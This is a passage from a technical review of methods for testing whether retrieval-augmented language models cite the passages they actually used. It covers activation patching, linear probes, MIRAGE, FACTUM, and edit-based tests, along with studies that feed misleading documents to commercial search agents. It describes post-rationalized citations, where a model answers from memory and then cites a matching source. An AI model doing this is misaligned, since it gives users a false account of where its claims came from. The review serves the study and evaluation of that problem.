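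Researchers can't easily correct for such changes. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that post-training shifts the balance between memory and context inconsistently across model families. Even unrelated text in the prompt could change how much a model relied on its memory. A rate measured on a fine-tuned copy therefore can't be assumed to hold for the deployed model. Researchers can fill the top row of the four-way table without fine-tuning by testing the deployed model on facts that are invented or newer than its training cutoff.

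## Checking the tests against the model's internal activity

Tests that plant, edit or delete text run a model twice, and the second run is informative about the original answer only if the model worked the same way both times. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the insertion test relies on this assumption and that only the model's internal states could confirm it. Researchers have since examined the internal activity of models that cite passages, but not to test this assumption.

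### What could confirm the assumption

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, also called an MLP, processes each token separately. The intermediate values are called activations, and researchers can record or overwrite any of them in an open-weight model.

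Part of the assumption holds automatically because a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. Adding "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 can't change the activations for passages 1 to 3, but it can still affect how the model uses those passages when it reads the question and writes the answer.

To check this, a researcher could stop the question and all later tokens from attending to passage 1 and measure how much less likely "Ledger" becomes. They could do this with and without the planted words, then repeat both measurements for passage 4. If blocking passage 1 had the same effect in both runs and blocking passage 4 had no effect in either, the planted words would have moved the citation without changing the source of the answer. If blocking passage 4 made "Ledger" less likely only when the planted words were present, the new citation would point to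 a passage that influenced the answer.

This would be an internal version of the deletion test. It leaves the text intact, but as with deletion, the model can still hide a passage's contribution by producing the same answer from memory. Attention weights wouldn't establish that contribution either, because they measure how much a head draws from each token, not whether that affects the answer.

### Activation patching

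Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones change its behaviour. *How Do LLMs Cite?*, presented at the European Conference on Information Retrieval in 2026, uses this method to study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. Maria Heuss, one of its two authors, also worked on the original insertion test.

The procedure has five steps:

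1. Ask a question and supply a one-sentence document that answers it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." This is the clean run.
2. Ask the same question with a sentence of the same form about something else. This is the corrupted run.
3. In both runs, measure how strongly the model prefers to start a citation after its answer. The measure is the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of an opening square bracket minus the logit of a full stop.
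4. Copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and let the model finish its computation.
5. Calculate how much of the difference between the two runs this restores:

score = (patched preference − corrupted preference) / (clean preference − corrupted preference)

For example, if the preference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one to see which parts the model needs in order to cite.

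The questions came from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The prompt told the model to use and cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. The two documents for each question were the same length in tokens, so that their activations lined up. The researchers analysed only questions that shared a sentence template and for which the two runs clearly preferred opposite tokens.

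### The components that govern citation

No single component controlled the citations. The process seems to start when the MLP in the first layer processes "Uganda" in the document. Information from there reaches "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activation at that one word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. The researchers interpret this activation as a mark that the document mentions the same entity as the question.

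Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10–30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold before the model cites. Later components, including the MLP in layer 16 and a head in layer 24, raise the bracket's score relative to the full stop's. Because the measure is a difference, it often can't show whether a component encourages citing or discourages ending the sentence. (Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also study the internal mechanisms that connect a response to its context.)

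The researchers then strengthened or weakened these components by multiplying their outputs. Multiplying by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations. With a stricter selection of components, multiplying by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On the full PopQA set, strengthening the components also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents.

The effect carried over to HotpotQA, where the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. These interventions show that the components influence how readily the model cites, but not that it cites the documents it used, since strengthening the components could add a citation to an answer from memory.

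### Entity matching and the choice of comparison

*How Do LLMs Cite?* concludes that the model relies heavily on shallow cues, especially on whether the document and the question mention the same entity. The patching results support the idea that the model uses this cue, but the two documents compared differed in more than the entity. The table shows how other comparison documents could separate the possible cues.

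| Comparison document | What differs from the Kampala document |
|---|---|
| A sentence about another country's capital | The entity and the fact |
| A sentence about Uganda's largest lake | The fact, but not the country |
| A sentence naming another city as Uganda's capital | Only the answer |

The study used the first kind. A model that only matched entities would also cite the sentence about the lake, while one that checked for the requested fact would not. Patching between the Kampala and lake documents would then show which components make that distinction.

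The paper also argues that the model can choose its citations through a process that runs in parallel with answering. If the citation depended on how the model had produced the answer, one might expect activations at the answer token to be among the most decisive for citation, but they weren't. However, the researchers didn't map how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't check whether the two processes overlap. They also describe the late signals as coming together at the answer token, which makes the claim that this token isn't decisive hard to interpret.

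In their HotpotQA tests, strengthening the citation components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. This suggests that the components affect answers as well as citations, perhaps because some of them help the model read documents more generally.

### What this implies for planted words

The insertion test adds words from the answer to a passage, whereas the patching study found a match between the document and the question. The two kinds of match may work together. The cartoon passage already mentioned the Joker, so it shared an entity with the question before anyone added Ledger's name. The Nixon passage contained "Carl Weathers" after the insertion but still had nothing about *Rocky*.

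If a model cites a passage only when it has both a shared topic and matching answer words, planted words should move citations more often in passages on the right topic. They did for Command-R+, though some of those passages may have supported the claim. The patching study tested a different model, Llama, and gave it only one document at a time, so it shows what determines whether Llama cites a document, but not what determines which of five passages a model cites.

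The patching study makes shallow matching a more credible explanation for a moved citation. It doesn't show whether Llama produced the answer "Kampala" from the document or from memory.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

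p(memory) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Brink and colleagues trained their main probe on a weighted average of activations from all layers, taken at the first token the model generates.

To get labels without using passages that contradict the model's memory, the researchers selected names from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and tested whether the model could produce each one unaided. For example, it had to name the king of England during the Battle of Evesham, Henry III. They asked for each name in three ways and counted it as known if any attempt succeeded. If the name was known, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. If it was unknown, they left it in and removed a different name, so that the label couldn't be inferred from whether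 a name was missing.

The table shows how the probe did on these examples and on later tests with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

| Case | Passage | Expected source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known name, held-out examples | Right topic, name removed | Memory | Macro-F1 0.91–0.92, both rows together |
| Unknown name, held-out examples | Contains the name | Passage | As above |
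| Known answer | Random paragraph | Memory | 92% classified as memory |
| Decoy | Unrelated text containing the answer | Presumably memory | Accuracy 0.724 |
| Known answer | Original paragraph | Unknown | 87.1% classified as passage |

Macro-F1 averages a per-class score that combines the share of that class's cases the probe finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Classifiers given only the passages' text scored about 0.65–0.67, so the wording helped predict the labels, but not well enough to explain the probe's 0.91–0.92.

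The decoy test checks for a different shortcut, in which the probe only detects that the answer appears somewhere in the passage. The 0.724 score is accuracy, not macro-F1, and comes from Llama-3.1-8B. A nonlinear probe scored only 0.541, although it had done slightly better than the linear probe on the held-out examples. A probe can therefore do well on ordinary examples while relying heavily on a shortcut.

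Brink and colleagues describe 0.724 as well above chance. But if memory is the expected source for every decoy, a probe that always answered "memory" would score 100%, so 50% isn't a meaningful baseline. The other 28% of verdicts also may not be errors. A decoy resembles the Nixon passage with "Carl Weathers" added, and the model could have used the name as a hint, in which case "passage" might be the right verdict.

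They also tested the probe on prompts that contradicted what the model knew, labelling each answer by whether it followed the prompt or the model's own knowledge, as in the substitution test. The probe's macro-F1 fell to 0.77–0.81, but this was still better than the 0.64–0.76 scored by an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. The probe and the substitution test therefore agree to some extent. But the probe's training data consist mainly of names, while Abbas and colleagues' substitution labels cover only numbers, so the probe can't simply replace their test.

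### Whether anyone can verify the 87.1%

Brink and colleagues conclude from the 87.1% figure that models overwhelmingly use the passage when either source could supply the answer. They point out that a probe detecting only stored knowledge would have classified these answers as coming from memory.

It is harder to rule out the earlier possibility that the probe detects whether the passage contains the answer, rather than whether the model used it. In the training data, the passage contained the answer in every case labelled "passage" and in no case labelled "memory", so a probe that detected only the answer's presence could do well on every test with a known source. It could then classify most of the ambiguous answers as coming from the passage, regardless of which source the model had used.

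No labels exist to settle this, but one partial check is to keep the passage's fact and change its wording. The passage could call the king "Henry of Winchester", another name for Henry III that a model would be less likely to use unaided. If the model copied that name, the passage must have influenced its answer, but the model could still have recalled who the king was and taken only the name from the passage. If it wrote "Henry III", the result would be inconclusive.

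An answer may also draw on both the passage and memory. Brink and colleagues cite earlier work which found that largely separate attention circuits carry knowledge from the two sources, and that both kinds of knowledge can be present at the same time. If both contribute to "Henry III", neither label describes the answer properly, and the 87.1% might reflect which contribution is larger.

### Human support labels as a test of MIRAGE

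MIRAGE, an early method for generating citations from internal activity, shows how validation can fail to capture faithfulness. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The method first compares the model's prediction for each answer token with and without the passages, and keeps the tokens whose predictions change most. For each of these, it uses gradients to find the words in the passages that most affect the model's preference for that token over the one it would have written without the passages. It then cites the passages that contain those words.

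MIRAGE's first step has the same weakness as the deletion test. If the model would have written "Berlin" without the retrieved documents, MIRAGE may give no citation even if the model copied the word from one of them.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements of whether each document supported the answer. They used 1,144 test examples in five languages for which the model reproduced the answer that people had judged. MIRAGE's citations matched the judgements in 83.4% of cases, or 86.7% after calibration on labelled examples. An entailment checker with machine translation matched them in 84.2%. For longer answers, the researchers had no human labels and used an entailment checker as the reference.

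These comparisons measure citation correctness. If a model ignored a supporting document and answered from memory, a method that accurately traced the answer should not cite that document. The method would disagree with the human label, so a more faithful method could score lower.

One of the paper's examples shows the same problem in reverse. The model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, but according to document 3, the code stops a siren that someone has set off by accident. The model and the entailment checker both cited document 3, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the statement. But the model may well have drawn the statement from document 3 and got it wrong, in which case MIRAGE missed the source of the error.

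### Unsupported citations as a test of FACTUM

FACTUM is a newer method that detects unsupported citations instead of generating new ones. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, calculate four scores at the token where the model writes a citation number:

- **Contextual alignment** compares the activations at the citation number with those of the passage tokens that the model attends to.
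- **Attention-sink use** is the share of attention that goes to the first token of the input, which some researchers think helps models combine information.
- **Parametric force** measures the size of the change that the feed-forward network makes to the token's activations.
- **Pathway alignment** measures whether the changes made by the attention heads and the feed-forward network point in the same direction.

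The researchers reduced these measurements to one feature per score and trained classifiers on reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each cited document supported the statement. In a check of 100 judgements, it agreed with people at a kappa of 0.68. The data contained 301 citations from the 3B model, 93 of them unsupported, and 572 from the 8B model, 107 of them unsupported.

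The best AUROC was 0.737, on the 8B model. Perplexity, a standard measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, reached 0.670 without any of the four scores. At the chosen threshold, only about a third of the citations that FACTUM flagged were unsupported.

The labels also count post-rationalized citations as correct if the documents support the statements, so FACTUM learns to accept them.

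The internal scores don't solve this problem. Correct citations had higher parametric force, and Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's memory was confirming what it read. But a model that answered from memory and then found a matching document could produce the same pattern. Parametric force may not even measure recall, since *How Do LLMs Cite?* found that feed-forward networks help match entities and trigger citations.

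Dassen and colleagues also argue that correct citations depend on different internal patterns in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. On the 8B model, pathway alignment was lower for correct citations in the best classifier's feature set, but higher in the other two classifiers' feature sets.

### From a detectable signal to a source

A probe can show that activations contain information about an answer's source, but the model may never use that information. Changing a component of the model can show that it affects the output. For example, if shifting activations in the direction the probe associates with memory made a model answer 2007 instead of the edited 1967, that would be evidence that the direction affects which source the model follows. Brink and colleagues mention earlier attempts to steer models this way but didn't try it with their own probe.

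Such an experiment would again require the passage to conflict with the model's memory. When both give 2007, shifting the activations might change which one the model uses without changing its answer, so the output couldn't confirm that the intervention had worked.

Researchers could learn more by measuring what each component contributes during the original run. They could first use cases with a known source to identify attention heads that copy facts from passages and components that recall facts from memory. Then, when the passage and memory both supply the answer 2007, they could measure how much each group directly raises that token's score. Because the passage would stay in place, recall from memory couldn't make up for its absence and hide its contribution. But the method would work only if the components worked the same way with both sources available as with only one, which would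 also need testing.

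## From test results to rates and decisions

Neither the experiments on passages nor the probes of internal activity show what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful. Several papers still report a rate, but these rates aren't directly comparable because each counts a different event in a different set of cases. The rate is 57% for Command-R+, while Qwen2.5-7B has 14% on one test and 8% on another. These figures therefore don't show that Command-R+ cites less faithfully than Qwen2.5-7B.

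### What each rate counts

| Test and result | Model | Dataset | What the researchers altered | Denominator | What they counted | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, 12% (Wallat and colleagues) | Command-R+ | Natural Questions | Added the answer's words to an unrelated document | 936 cases in which the statement reappeared | Citation of the altered document | How often bare words attract a citation |
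| Insertion, 57% (Wallat and colleagues) | Command-R+ | Natural Questions | Added the words to a relevant, uncited document | 476 cases in which the statement reappeared | Citation of the altered document | The same, but some documents may support the claim |
| Insertion, 14.0% (Khan and Bhuyan) | Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | Added four words to an uncited passage | 371 claims, with none filtered out afterwards | Citation of the altered passage | How often four words move a citation |
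| Substitution, 8.2% (Abbas and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | Replaced a number throughout the passages | 426 claims with a clear outcome | Answer keeps the original number | Resistance to a contradicting passage |
| Deletion, 77.6 points (Vohra and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | HybridQA | Removed the passage containing the answer | 64 preselected cases | Fall in correct answers | Dependence on the passage in those cases |

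The last row even runs in the opposite direction, since a large number there is evidence that the model used its passage.

Testing every model on the same questions would remove some of these differences, but the insertion and substitution tests could still rank the models in opposite orders, as in the following example with three hypothetical models.

| Invented model | Insertion rate | Substitution rate | Ordinary citations that are unfaithful |
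|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every answer from a passage and cites it, along with any other passage containing the same words | 100% | 0% | Few, if passages rarely share the words |
| Answers from memory and cites only passages that support the answer | 0% | 100% | All |
| Does the same, but gives way whenever a passage contradicts it | 0% | 0% | All |

The insertion rate measures how easily citations move, and the substitution rate measures how often answers stay the same after an edit. Readers want to know the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, which is in the last column. The third model would pass both tests even though all its citations are unfaithful. Real models are presumably less extreme, but nobody knows how they are distributed between these cases, so neither rate can be converted into that share.

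Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their range of 1.2–15.7% differs from the 12–57% that Wallat and colleagues found. One is that the insertion test detects a citation attached without support, while the substitution test detects an answer produced without the passages. Another is that the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, which is also true of the 12%. Both of these reasons are sound.

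The third reason, which they call the most consequential, is that the unedited titles had inflated their own early results to between 12% and 22%. This made those results seem to agree with the lower end of the earlier range, but the agreement was a coincidence because the two sets of results measured different quantities. The inflation doesn't explain the remaining gap, because the insertion test replaces no values, so a year left in a title can't have inflated its rates.

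### Cases that never reach the denominator

Each rate also describes only the cases that passed the test's filters. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 149 of 499 Natural Questions items and broke the citation format on another 35, which left 315 answers containing the 371 claims in the table. On QAMPARI, the search agent Search-R1 declined to answer 259 of 500 questions and broke the format on 55, which left 186 questions, compared with 241 for the base model.

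The agent and its base model were therefore tested on partly different questions. If Search-R1 tends not to answer the questions that are hardest to cite sources for, its rate looks better than it should. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but see no sign of it in their data. Comparing the two models only on questions that both answered would largely resolve this uncertainty, though with a smaller sample.

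Declined questions also matter because they are the ones a model might answer from memory, citing something anyway, if it weren't instructed to decline. We can learn little about them from a test that uses this prompt.

The two insertion studies also differ in how they count cases where the original statement is missing from the second answer. Wallat and colleagues exclude these cases from the denominator, while Khan and Bhuyan include them, which lowers their rate.

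The substitution test requires an editable number, which can exclude far more cases. On ELI5, only 132 of 800 answers had one, and only 89 of those gave a clear outcome, so the published rate of 4.5% (4 of 89) covers about one question in nine.

By these counts, a third of the editable ELI5 cases and 29% of the editable QAMPARI cases were undetermined. The paper's limitations section gives the undetermined share as 19–24%, which evidently refers to ASQA. On ELI5, the share of parametric cases would be 3% if all 43 undetermined cases were contextual and 36% if all were parametric.

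### When a warning is worth showing

Even an imperfect test could be useful if a system used it to warn readers about suspicious citations. A warning on a faithful citation wastes some of the reader's time, while an unfaithful citation with no warning leaves the reader with a false idea of where the claim came from. Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends on the relative harm of these two errors and on how often the warnings are right.

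Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed parametric claim cost c. Precision, P, is the share of flagged claims that really are parametric. An average flag then avoids a cost of cP and adds a cost of 1 − P:

gain per flag = cP − (1 − P) = P(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only when P is greater than 1/(1 + c). If a miss is as bad as a false flag, more than half the flags must be right. If a miss is three times as bad, more than a quarter must be right, and if it is five times as bad, more than a sixth.

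At Qwen2.5-7B's measured rate of 8.2%, 82 of 1,000 claims would be parametric and 918 contextual. A hypothetical detector that catches 60% of the parametric claims and wrongly flags 20% of the contextual ones would raise about 49 correct flags and 184 false ones, for a precision of 21%. It would miss about 33 parametric claims.

| Cost of a miss, c | Precision needed | Total cost with no flags | Total cost with the detector |
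|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82 | 217 |
| 3 | 25% | 246 | 283 |
| 5 | 17% | 410 | 349 |

The detector is worth using only if a miss does nearly four times as much harm as a false flag. It does better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.70, and a claim it flags is about two and a half times as likely to be parametric as an average claim. But there are eleven times as many contextual claims as parametric ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. To reach 50% precision while still catching 60% of parametric claims, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 5%.

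Abbas and colleagues ran this calculation on their own detector and six models. Precision peaked at 0.45, so at equal costs flagging made things worse on every model. (They found one small gain on ELI5, from three correct flags and one false one, and dismissed it as noise.)

The peak precision came from Qwen2.5-14B, on a set in which one claim in five was parametric. That matches the model's 20% parametric rate, which leaves out answers that reported the false value and objected to it. The headline rate, which includes them, is 13.3%. If those answers would score like other contextual ones, including them would lower the peak precision to about a third.

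At a cost ratio of 3, the detector saved 32.1% of the total cost on Qwen2.5-14B, 7.4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and nothing on the other three models. At a ratio of 5, the largest saving was 46%, again on Qwen2.5-14B, but it required flagging 35% of all claims as suspect.

Part of that 46% reduction is possible without a detector. When one claim in five is parametric and a miss counts five times as much as a false flag, putting a warning on every claim already reduces the weighted error by 20% compared with using no warnings. The reported reductions also use whichever number of flags worked best on the same data, so a system that had to fix the number in advance would probably achieve less.

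The right value of c depends on the reader. A reader who only wants to confirm a fact loses almost nothing when a correct citation is post-rationalized, so c is close to zero and hardly any detector would be precise enough. For a reader tracing which document misled a system, c could be large. A bigger problem is that P is estimated from labels made with edited passages, so a detector's precision on ordinary claims is unknown.

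### Current commercial models and search agents

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an insertion or substitution test of citations on a leading commercial model. Several 2026 studies come close in different ways.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) come closest to testing a deployed product. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as footballers' clubs and details on drug labels. They then questioned GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search switched on. In August 2026, for example, they asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes with a citation to PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had held the job since March.

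In this study, a citation is "unfaithful" if the cited page contradicts the answer. This happened in 2.6% of Luna's graded answers, but never for control facts that hadn't changed. A contradiction shows that the page doesn't support the answer, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Luna could have taken Chriss's name from memory, an outdated page, or the question.

The rate also depends on the setup. When Walters and colleagues gave each model the same frozen search results, the rate was 1.0% for Luna and 9.4% for the small open-weight model qwen3-8b, whose rate on the control facts was 4.0%. Most prompts required a fixed answer line to make grading easier. In a separate check, that line alone lowered Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 percentage points, so the deployed rates are probably too low.

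Luna answered 53.6% of its searches from the snippets in the results, without opening a page. Across the seven configurations with frozen results, 6.4% of snippet-only answers had unfaithful citations, compared with 2.3% of answers that cited an opened page. This doesn't show that opening a page prevents the error, because models may open pages for different kinds of question. A substitution test on a system that answers from snippets would have to edit the snippets as well as the pages. Otherwise, a model that read the original value in a snippet would seem to have remembered it, as happened with the unedited titles.

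*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, a Gemini model and two open-weight models responded to false documents about facts that all five had learned. In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the document's false answer most of the time on every dataset except one, whose claims were blatantly false. The models pointed out the conflict in only about a third of responses.

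The study didn't test citations, but it shows that in a substitution test on these models, a large minority of answers would contain objections to the edited passage. Researchers would need a rule for handling those answers before they started. For Gemini and the open-weight models, the conflict also came up more often in the reasoning than in the answers, so counting objections in the answers would miss cases where it appeared only in the reasoning.

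Selvam and Ghosh changed how many times GPT-5.4, a commercial model, cited a document by changing how the document was presented. A version with headings and lists received 0.50 more citations per answer than a version in plain paragraphs (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). The effect on whether the model cited the document at all was inconclusive. Each document had a competitor that supported the same fact, so the study shows which sources the model cites when more than one supports a fact, but doesn't measure which source it relied on.

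Researchers have run similar partial tests on deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave misleading documents to Gemini Deep Research and two open frameworks and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion. The source's apparent authority substantially affected this count, while its rank in the search results had little effect. This is good evidence that documents influence such reports, but the rate describes the reports' conclusions rather than the faithfulness of their citations.

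Most other work on these systems measures support, meaning whether the cited passages back up the claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites support rates from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) also measures support, for four open models, although its title uses the word "faithfulness".

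*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) sorts claims by whether cited pages, uncited search results or neither support them. It suggests that the unsupported claims may come from the model's memory. Some may, but a model can also produce an unsupported claim by misreading a page, and a claim that a cited page supports can still come from memory.

Testing is also harder when several agents divide the work. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describe a report-writing agent that draws on a plan, short notes from other agents and a list of checked web addresses. This agent can cite a web page that it knows only through another agent's one-page note. Removing the web page when the agent starts writing would change nothing, so a tester would have to remove it earlier and rerun the research.

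### Tests that need only the documents

Limited access only partly explains the lack of results for commercial models. Abbas and colleagues say they used open-weight models because their method needs token probabilities with and without the passages, which closed frontier models don't expose. Their detector does need these probabilities, but their substitution test needs only the answers to two versions of the passages, so anyone who can supply passages to a commercial model could run it. The same is true of the insertion test and of deletion tests that compare newly written answers, which Jain and Vedam ran on GPT-5.2.

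Leave-one-out scores, ContextCite and the *SelfCite* reward require the probability the model assigns to a fixed answer when the passages change. Probes and activation patching require the model's weights or activations, so they can be used only on open models or by the companies that own closed ones.

A product that runs its own searches is harder to test because the tester doesn't choose the pages. Selvam and Ghosh recorded a search agent's whole conversation, changed one thing in it, and had the model regenerate only the final answer. Walters and colleagues instead used facts that had changed in the real world. After a footballer changes clubs, for example, the new club appears on the web while the old one remains in the model's weights. This is a kind of natural substitution test, except that the new value is true rather than false and implausible. The results are messy because outdated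 pages stay online and the model could sometimes guess the new value, as Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching.

Commercial systems' answers to the same prompt also tend to vary between runs. Selvam and Ghosh estimate that this randomness caused 45% of the variance in the effects they measured from single answers. Averaging k answers per prompt would divide that part of the variance by k.

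### What to report with a rate

Most of the misreadings in this section would have been harder to make if every published rate had come with six pieces of information:

1. The alteration, including the exact words or values, where they went, and how far a number moved.
2. The result with nothing altered. Khan and Bhuyan advise researchers to demonstrate that this baseline is zero instead of assuming it.
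3. The exclusions, with a count for every stage between the questions asked and the claims scored, separately for each model.
4. The numerator and denominator beside each percentage, as in 273 of 476.
5. An interval that treats the question as the unit. Claims from one answer share their passages and often their errors, and the 864 RAGTruth claims came from at most 291 answers. Khan and Bhuyan therefore resampled whole questions. Selvam and Ghosh also grouped questions about the same fact, which reduced 113 pairs of documents to 89 independent groups.
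6. The claim that the result licenses, stated in terms of the alteration.

In a test of Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, researchers added four words from the answer to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited. Of 499 questions, the model declined to answer 149 and broke the format on 35. The remaining questions produced 371 claims, and the citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of them, or 14.0%. Resampling the questions gave an interval of 10.4–17.8%. No citations moved when the words were absent. The result supports the claim that, with this prompt and these passages, adding four words from the answer redirects about one citation in seven.
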